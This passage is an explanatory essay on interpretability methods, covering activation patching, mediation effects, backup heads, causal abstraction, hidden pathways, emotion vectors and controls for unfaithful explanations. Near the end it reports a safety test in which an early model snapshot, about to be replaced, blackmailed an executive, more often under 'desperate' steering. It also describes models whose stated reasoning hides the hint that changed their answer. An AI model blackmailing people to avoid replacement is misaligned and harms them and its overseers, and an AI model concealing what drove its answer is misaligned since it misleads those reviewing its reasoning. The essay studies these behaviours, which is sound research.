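2. runs it on the original input with the sender's output taken from the comparison run, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and records what the receiver would now compute;
3. runs it on the original input once more, changes only the receiver to the recorded value, and measures the answer.

This can separate two cases that look the same when one patches single states. In the first, the fingerprint state affects the verdict only through an alarm state, as with the panicking juror. In the second, the fingerprint state affects the verdict directly, and the alarm state, which also responds to the fingerprints, strengthens the effect, as with a juror whom the report both convinces and horrifies. The direct connection from the fingerprint state to the verdict has an effect only in the second case.

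An experimenter testing a path from evidence to answer has to send a change in the evidence through the whole path and measure the result at the end, because testing each link separately can mislead. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He survives because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but without the boulder he would have survived anyway. Likewise, evidence might affect a network's internal state, and that state might affect the answer, even though the evidence makes no difference to the answer. Mueller expects such cases to be common in networks.

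*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test of whether an explanation is complete. The researcher lists every path that supposedly matters, feeds the comparison input into all the others, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The paper applied the test to a small model's ability to repeat earlier text, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already appeared. In the accepted explanation, one attention head records which token preceded each token, and another uses this to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. The paths in that explanation accounted for 28 per cent of the effect. Adding paths through which the first layer passes on information about the token at the same position raised the figure to 49 per cent. The accepted explanation was therefore partly right, but even the extended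 version left about half of the effect unexplained.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers use definitions from the study of causation to say how much of an effect runs through a given state. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes whatever the extra aspirin does. To find its direct effect, we would give each patient the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find its indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. We can't observe one patient both with and without the drug, but we can run one network on both of the inputs we want to compare.

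Let Y(1) be the score difference on the original input and Y(0) the score difference on the comparison. Let M be an internal state, and let Y(1, M(0)) be the result of running the model on the original input with M set to its value from the comparison. Then:

- total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)
- direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)
- indirect effect by restoring M = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)
- indirect effect by removing M = Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))

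The direct effect is whatever bypasses M. Adding it to the indirect effect by removing always gives the total, but adding it to the indirect effect by restoring may not. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two indirect effects differ by an *interaction*:

Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0).

The interaction is positive when the rest of the network amplifies M's contribution and negative when it makes part of that contribution redundant. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the restoring version, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the removing version, so readers need to check the formula in each paper.

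### A route through support and a route through alarm

Suppose that evidence e is 1 in the original summary and 0 in the comparison. It sets two internal states, s = e, which represents how well the evidence supports Mansour's guilt, and a = e, which represents alarm. The answer score is

y = 2s + a.

The score is 3 with the evidence and 0 without it, so the total effect is 3. Restoring s in the comparison run raises the score from 0 to 2, and removing s from the original run lowers it from 3 to 1. By both methods, 2 points of the effect run through support and the remaining point runs through alarm.

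If the score is capped at 2, y is the smaller of 2s + a and 2. The total effect falls to 2, and the methods no longer give the same result.

| Effect of changing | No cap, restore | No cap, remove | Cap, restore | Cap, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (s) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alarm (a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under the cap, restoring support alone produces the whole effect and restoring alarm alone produces half of it, which adds up to 150 per cent. Removing support alone eliminates half the effect, and removing alarm alone eliminates none of it. The interaction is −1 for each state, because each makes part of the other's contribution redundant. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the effect *really* runs through alarm.

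Restoring comes close to McCain's requirement that a reason be enough by itself to sustain the belief. Support alone produces the full score with the cap, but 2 of the 3 points without it. Whether 2 points are enough depends on how high the score must be for the model to answer "guilty".

We can't tell from the numbers which route is deviant. If we exchanged the labels, so that alarm had a weight of 2 and support a weight of 1, we would get the same figures with the rows swapped. We have to establish separately what each state represents and how it affects the answer. Even if the whole effect passes through a state correctly labelled "support", the route could be deviant, as the case of the surgeon and the juror suggests.

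The methods also disagree in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both kinds of indirect effect and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.996 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task of matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, where the two inputs differed by one word. It fell to 0.15 in the medium-sized GPT-2 on a task about names, where the inputs were less similar. The researchers also proved that the interaction has an upper limit, which shrinks as the two inputs produce more similar internal states. This is a good reason to change as little as possible between the inputs.

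### Backups

In the name task, a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small correctly scores "Mary" above "John", largely through three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. The margin between the two names' scores fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight *backup* heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

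Someone who removed only the three main heads might conclude that they hardly matter. We could make the same mistake about a person. Suppose Miss Knowit bases her verdict on the evidence, but would have based it on Mansour's suspicious looks if the judge had excluded the evidence. She would have reached the same verdict without the evidence, even though she based her actual verdict on it. Philosophers of causation call this *preemption*. In their standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, so the bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown.

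Sally's case differs from preemption because her good reason and her wish are both at work, and either alone would sustain her belief. This is *overdetermination* proper, and it is closer to the capped example. Mueller describes a version in which two neurons feed a third whose output levels off, so removing either neuron changes little. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. He thought components with similar effects usually add to each other, so each stays visible. Backups usually compensate only in part, so the component they replace often stays visible too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the compensation was about 70 per cent.

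A backup is harder to find before it has taken over. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement of single components in the intact model. They instead remove the known components and look for others whose importance grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But the experimenter must already know which components to remove.

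In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead hold other components at their original values while removing the one under test. This is like stipulating that Billy's rock misses, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. McCain does the same when he switches off Sally's wish before testing her reason. When the researchers scored the name-copying heads in the ordinary way, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When they averaged over many choices of which later components to hold fixed, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

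They average because nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed. Holding all later components fixed worsened the results in GPT-2 small and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, though it helped in one respect in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Even the list of backups is uncertain. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examines the four backup heads that behave most like the main ones, and three of them had about the same effect on the answer whether or not the main heads were working.

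### Matching the network to a simpler causal model

Patching can locate the states that matter without explaining what they do together. *Causal abstraction* tests such an explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the general theory, which also covers patching and mediation, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The researcher writes down a simple causal model, for instance one in which the evidence sets a variable called "support" and support sets the verdict, and pairs each variable with an internal state of the network. She then swaps the value of support between two inputs in the simple model, and swaps the paired state in the network. If the two systems give the same answer after every such swap, the simple model is an abstraction of the network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), matches in large models will probably be only approximate.

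A simple model can match every verdict and still leave out a route. Suppose that in the example without the cap, the model answers "guilty" when the score is at least 2. Swapping s then decides the verdict whatever a is, so the simple model with only "support" in it passes every test, even though a third of the score comes from alarm. The researcher would notice the omission only by comparing scores instead of verdicts, or by using evidence that produced more alarm than usual.

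Pairing variables with states is another weak point. Researchers usually have to search for the state that corresponds to "support", often by training a small function to translate between the network's numbers and the variable. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. Liu and Chen also show that swapping states can produce the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

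### Attribution graphs

With patching, the researcher needs a comparison input, and with causal abstraction, a hypothesis. An *attribution graph* starts from a single input and a single predicted token. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, describe how to build one. Researchers train a *replacement model* that imitates parts of the network but expresses its internal states as a large number of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each has a recognisable content, such as fingerprints. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. An arrow from one node to another has the weight

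activity of the source × strength of its influence on the target.

In the example without the cap, the arrow from support to the answer would have a weight of 1 × 2 = 2, and the arrow from alarm a weight of 1 × 1 = 1.

Such graphs have revealed suspicious routes in real models, but they have limits. They describe the replacement model, so anything they suggest about the original network is a hypothesis to test by patching. A dormant backup does not appear, because only active features become nodes. Each arrow has a single weight, so it cannot show that alarm would matter only if support were missing. A graph also explains just one token, so graphing a long piece of written reasoning in full takes a great deal of computation. Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by tracing only a few informative tokens in each sentence.

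### How well the methods work

MIB compares methods on four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The largest of its models has eight billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. One part of the benchmark asks for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections most important for a task. If m is the score difference, the *faithfulness* of a circuit is

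(m(circuit alone) − m(everything removed)) ÷ (m(whole network) − m(everything removed)).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, and a faithfulness of 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit can leave them out. Mueller and colleagues found the best circuits with methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that learn which components to keep.

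The other part tests methods for finding which internal states carry a given variable, as causal abstraction requires. A method that learns the match from examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting internal states into many simpler parts, did no better than the network's individual numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which combining several methods improved the circuits, as did discarding components with unstable effects. More flexible, non-linear methods brought large gains in locating variables. Sutter and colleagues' proof makes those gains hard to interpret, since some of them may come from the translation rather than from the network.

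*Slaying the Hydra* reports a more recent comparison on five tasks in three models. It scores circuits by how much damage their removal does, with extra weight for small circuits and a best possible score of 1. Patching heads one at a time scored 0.64 on average, despite the trouble with backups. The new method, which tests heads in groups, scored 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with settings chosen for each task. With settings chosen for each task, it had a clearer advantage in finding circuits whose removal damaged the intended task and spared the others, scoring 0.54 against 0.47. With one setting per model, it scored only 0.48 on that measure. On the largest model, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for patching every head.

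The results still depend heavily on the choice of measure. In a separate test on MIB's tasks, an older method's circuits scored higher than the new method's on a measure that rewards circuits for outperforming the whole network. But on a measure that penalises any departure from the network's own performance, the older method's circuits scored 1.0 out of 12, while the new method's scored 9.1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends looking for a pattern of results. Restoring the proposed circuit should bring back the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and replacing it with something simpler should preserve the behaviour. These results should also hold for inputs that the researcher did not use to find the circuit. For Mansour's trial, that would mean testing a proposed route on other defendants and other kinds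 of evidence. Such a test would depart much further from the fixed sentence patterns of the name task than any of these benchmarks does.

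## When the experiment itself creates the route

Patching can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Even if the answer then changes as expected, the patched state may not be how the evidence ordinarily reaches the answer. The patch may have worked through a *hidden pathway*, a route that ordinary inputs never use but that an intervention can switch on, just as a thief can start a car by joining two wires when its owner uses a key. In that case, the deviant route operates only in the experiment, and the model may ordinarily base its answers on the evidence in some other, normal way.

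### Two numbers that do nothing alone

The standard demonstration comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their smallest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. From an input x it computes three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The third number carries x to the output. The first also varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

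Researchers often patch a *direction*, a fixed combination of internal numbers, and leave the rest of the state alone. Suppose we run the network on 1, so that its state is (1, 0, 1), and patch in the state from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The two states differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch splits this difference, adding 2 to each of the first two numbers. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output, twice the second number plus the third, is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third number would have given the same output, but the patch left that number unchanged. Instead, it used the difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, to change the second. The second number does affect the output, but it normally carries no information about the input.

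Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the name task with Mary and John. The network uses information about which name came first, which attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass to the name-copying heads in later layers. Between the two groups lies an operation in layer 8 that processes each position separately, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The researchers searched for a direction there with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as required. The results were:

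| What they patched | Fall in the score difference between the names |
|---|---|
| The trained direction in layer 8's operation | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the component that later layers cannot read | 13.5% |
| The operation's whole state | −8% (the right name gained) |
| A trained direction in the running total after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| That direction without the component that the name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% |

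A fall of more than 100 per cent means that on average the model came to score the wrong name above the right one. The trained direction hardly depends on the unread component when it is in the running total, which everything passes through, but most of its effect depends on that component when it is in layer 8's operation.

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these lost their effect when the unread component was removed. They expect such directions to be common. In GPT-2 small, each operation of this kind maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its state affect nothing but can still carry information. The researchers found a direction with a strong effect even after replacing the operation's weights with random ones.

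### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think the unexpected directions reflect how networks represent things.

Their main argument is that good directions also fail the test for an illusion. In the small network, the third number is obviously the right one to patch. But part of this direction also has no effect, since raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 doesn't change the output. If we remove that part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect. The misleading direction keeps 40 per cent. If we first rescale what is left of each direction to its full length,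 both keep the whole effect. Either way, the test does not identify the right direction in this network.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small case, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different parts of the network, which is a reason to take the ordinary description more seriously there.

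Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in layer 8's operation changed the model's choice of name in only about 4 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The score difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They add that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained on a single pair of facts, so the training may have found only a way to force one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection about small effects, arguing that one component rarely decides an answer alone and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to reverse it.

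If we want to know what an answer is based on, the label matters less than whether the network uses the pathway on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction that can change the answer is a real feature of the network. But if that direction is inactive whenever nobody intervenes, it is not how the evidence led to the answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patching a direction with patching the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch leaves the silent part of the network silent, so an effect that only the direction produces is not one the network produces itself. This identifies the direction in layer 8 as suspect, since patching it had an effect of 46.7 per cent, against −8 per cent for the whole state. But the comparison is only a warning sign, because the good direction in the running total also had a larger effect than the whole state, and the misleading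 direction in the three-number network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Patches often take a network outside its usual range of states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the states that a network reaches for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches of single coordinates, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in practice for three popular kinds of intervention.

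A departure is harmless to most conclusions if it cannot affect later layers, as when it changes only a number they don't use. It is harmful, or in their word "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway.

The same intervention can work through a network's ordinary route in one case and create a new route in another. One of the researchers' examples uses *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a network's internal states to strengthen or weaken a representation. A small network answers A when its score is above 0 and B otherwise. The researchers take the average difference between its states for A and its states for B, and add it to two states that normally lead to B. Both answers change to A. In one case the score rises to 0.25 through a unit that is also active for ordinary A inputs. In the other it rises to 0.5, entirely through a unit that no ordinary input activates. Someone who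 looked only at the answers would count both as the same kind of success, although the case with the higher score worked by the wrong route.

A departure can also do nothing in the situations a researcher tests but change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a number that represents the context. Normally this number must exceed 1 to produce a third answer, C, but after the intervention anything above 0.75 is enough. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

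Whether a departure from the model's usual activations matters depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to know whether adding a direction will make a model answer A doesn't need to know how it works, but the result is no evidence that the model ordinarily arrives at A that way. Grant and colleagues made departures smaller by penalising them while training the direction, but smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways. They did not settle how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

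### Planting pathways

Liu and Chen approached that problem by building hidden pathways into real models, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

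Each planted pathway has 24 units, and each unit stays at 0 until the model's state moves further in a certain direction than it does on any of the test sentences. The model therefore makes the same choices as before on all of these sentences, but an intervention that overshoots can activate the units. There are four versions. In the simplest, the new units act directly on the scores of possible next words. In another, they drive one of the model's own neurons, and in a third, they drive 64. In the hardest, they act through 128 of the model's neurons but keep each within its normal range, so that only the combination is abnormal.

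Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including patches, steering and trained directions. To find out how a successful intervention had worked, they repeated it with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked by the wrong route, through those units.

They then tested whether various detectors could identify these cases without that knowledge. They scored each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-route success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. If the wrong-route successes score 5 and 2 and the genuine ones 3 and 1, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. A detector below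 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

The obvious way to detect a wrong-route success is to measure how far the patched state is from the model's normal states. Two such distance measures never scored above 0.62 on either task. On the "he" or "she" task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-route successes tended to look more normal than the right-route ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change is enough to set off a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer by the model's own route often takes a larger change.

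### Clamping the later neurons

Their own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, looks at what happens after the patch. For every later neuron of the kind it covers, the researchers record the range of values in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

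(lead with the patch − lead with the patch and the clamps) ÷ typical lead in ordinary runs.

If clamping strengthens the answer, the contribution counts as 0. Suppose a patch puts "she" ahead of "he" by 3 points, the clamps reduce the lead to 0.5, and the typical lead is 2.5. The contribution is then (3 − 0.5) ÷ 2.5 = 1, so abnormal activity added as much as a typical lead.

For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of their range, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are partly a result of the experiment's design, because when the planted units are new, their normal value is 0, so clamping them is almost the same as switching them off.

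The pathways that keep every neuron within its range are a fairer test. For these pathways, Liu and Chen also tried a variant that moves the later activity to the nearest pattern typical of similar ordinary runs and then clamps it.

| Model | Task | Clamping only | Moving to a typical pattern, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | he/she | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | is/are | 0.94 | 0.90 |
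| Pythia-1.4B | he/she | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | is/are | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | he/she | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | is/are | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | he/she | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | is/are | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant usually helps, but on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen no detector was reliably better than chance. Liu and Chen treat this case as unsolved.

Even a perfect version of the test could only detect routes that an experimenter created, because it compares the model's activity with what the model ordinarily does. If a model regularly reached "guilty" through a representation of alarm, that activity would be within its normal range and the test would not flag it. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a route the model uses by itself is a good one.

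### How often it happens without planting

In the four models without planted pathways, the usual interventions hardly ever seemed to rely on abnormal activity. For every combination of model, task and type of intervention, at most 0.8 per cent of successes had a contribution above 1.

Liu and Chen also excluded the directions that carry most of the genuine signal from the search. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the strongest component and the usual trained direction excluded, the search still found directions that changed the answer in 24 to 33 per cent of cases. None of these 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1, which suggests that the genuine signal is spread over many directions. In Qwen, with the same exclusion, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" had contributions above 1, as did 10 of 71 on "he" or "she". The successes above 1 are only candidates, because nobody knows the true route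 in an unmodified model and clamping can make later components compensate.

The low rates are only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of their range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept them within it. The test also ignores attention and earlier positions in the text, and the largest model has only seven billion parameters.

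Searching for an effective direction makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained directions on the "he" or "she" task in models with planted pathways that push neurons out of range. In 81 to 100 per cent of the successes, more than half of the lead came from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal later activity during training reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when the search could not use the genuine signal, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes came through the planted pathways even with the penalty. So a trained direction that reliably changes the answer is weak evidence of how the model works unless the training discourages unnatural routes.

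### Mappings that fit anything

The proof that a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm for the same task comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It concerns the translations that causal abstraction uses to pair variables with internal states, and it assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always leave different states in every layer;
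- in every layer, some state leads to each possible answer;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. No two inputs leave the same state, so the whole input can be recovered from the state, and for any answer the algorithm requires, some state produces it. A flexible enough translation can use both facts to do the reasoning itself and then put the network in a state that outputs the answer, like the surgeon who read a juror's evidence and installed the fitting belief.

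Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They matched untrained Pythia models with random weights to an algorithm for the name task. After every swap of states, the models gave the answer that the algorithm predicted, even though untrained models cannot do the task. The match was just as good for model sizes that never learn the task.

Restricting the translation to linear functions, roughly rotations of the state, avoids the problem. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model learned the task. But there is good evidence that networks store some things nonlinearly. Researchers who use simple translations can therefore miss real structure, while complicated translations can lead them to find structure that isn't there. They have no principled way to choose between the two.

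The theorem proves only that a translation exists, not that one can be learned from limited examples or that it will work on new inputs. In a simpler task, one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried never scored much above 50 per cent, even with their most flexible translations. It is therefore worth testing a match on new kinds of input. Testing it on more sentences of the same kind is not enough, because the untrained models passed on held-out sentences.

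### Controls for what a state represents

An intervention can also mislead without a hidden pathway, because disturbing a network almost anywhere may change its output a little. To show that an effect depends on a particular piece of evidence, we need to compare it with the effect of a disturbance that is as similar as possible but doesn't carry that evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies this principle to models that explain their own answers.

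Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This cue made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why they had chosen it, one model mentioned the expert 6.4 per cent of the time and the other two less than 2 per cent. The cue might still have helped produce explanations that left it out, so Eftekharizadeh tested whether the internal states that produced the explanations varied with which option the cue had named.

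The study recommends three controls.

One control is to change the content of the inserted states. Copying states from the pass that answered the question into the pass that explains the answer shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying states from a pass in which the cue named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting states from another pass, whatever their content. In a corrected comparison, the difference due to the cue was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so it could well be 0.

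Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted, from the internal states, which option the cue had named. These directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the relevant direction changed the prediction of the explanation's next word by only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was small but clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with the same statistical spread. However, directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the cues, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A rule fixed in advance required this share to be reliably below half, so the result failed the test.

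It helps to measure how much each intervention changes the state, because removing two directions of equal length can change it by very different amounts, and a larger change may have a larger effect whatever the direction represents. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the scrambled directions changed the state about as much as removing the real ones (the ratio was between 0.83 and 1.04), so the size of the change does not explain why the scrambled directions did so well.

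A failed control means only that the experiment has not established that the explanation uses the cue. Each test changes only certain states, in a certain way and by a certain amount, and the cue might act through several positions at once, through a non-linear code or through components that nobody tested. Suppose a model convicted Mansour, and a scrambled direction affected its verdict as much as the direction for "the fingerprints match" did. We could no longer cite that effect as evidence that the verdict was based on the fingerprints, but we would have no new reason to think that it wasn't.

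Passing the controls is not conclusive either. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue's component with its value under the other cue passed the test, with an effect of 0.047 per cent of the natural change. But the real direction changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled one and twelve times as much as the random one, which could account for the difference in effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so even a genuine effect might have been a response to that agreement rather than to which option the expert had named.

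## Suspicious routes found in real models: through emotion, from the answer backwards, and from a hint

Researchers have also reported suspicious routes that nobody built into the models. Some run through representations of emotion, as the panicking juror's route ran through her horror. In one experiment, a model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested and presented the result as a calculation. In many other experiments, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

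### Emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal states from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average for all emotions from the average for each one, and called the resulting direction that emotion's vector. They also removed whatever varied most in emotionally neutral text, since it could disturb the measurements while being unrelated to emotion.

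The vectors passed some basic checks. On documents unrelated to the stories, each was most active on passages about the corresponding emotion. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of words like "urgent" and "bankrupt". Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, pointed in similar directions. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of emotional people and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

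### Fear that rises with the dose

To check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers changed a single number in a message. In one set, a user reports taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. The researchers measured this at the last token before the model's reply.

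In another message, the user feels wonderful after taking a dose of some number of milligrams and asks for help getting more. The two versions are identical except that the dose is 1,000 in one and 8,000 in the other. The early layers showed no clear difference between them, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the vector's activity depended on the danger and not on the user's mood.

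So the model's representation of fear depends on what the dose means, unlike the juror's panic, which a smudged print would have set off as easily as a perfect one. But the researchers only measured the states here and did not change them, so we can't tell from this result whether the fear representation affects the model's advice. The model's representation of the danger might cause both the warning and the strong "afraid" signal, with neither causing the other.

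The vectors' activity just before a reply predicts their activity in the reply, though this evidence is also only correlational. In a test on eight other messages, the correlation with their activity in the first 20 tokens of the reply was 0.87 for activity just before the reply and 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

### Steering a model's preferences

The researchers did intervene when they studied preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used its choices to calculate an *Elo rating* for each activity, a score also used to rank chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465,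 formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping with the fraud 583.

Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector the correlation was −0.74. This could be because people describe attractive activities in cheerful words, so the researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal states, in the middle layers, while it processed the words for half of the activities. The added vector was half as long as a typical internal state.

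Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after the gain and about 15 per cent after the loss. The researchers tried 35 vectors, and the effect of each closely followed its original correlation with the ratings (r = 0.85).

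These results are hard to explain as the effect of just any disturbance, because additions of the same strength moved the ratings in opposite directions. They show that the content of the vectors matters to the model's stated preferences. It is less clear how much the vectors contribute when nobody adds anything, since adding a vector half as long as the state is a large change. The addition might also change how the model represents the activity, so that it no longer represents the fraud as a fraud. Sofroniew and colleagues separately examined how steering affects the model's understanding of the options.

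### Blackmail and cheating

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

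*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that the blackmail rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0 when they steered in the opposite direction.

Without steering, the "desperate" vector became active as the model processed the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again during the model's own response, peaking as the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and settled on blackmail. The first activation probably represents the executive's desperation rather than Alex's, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors generally represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text and do not track one character's mood over time.

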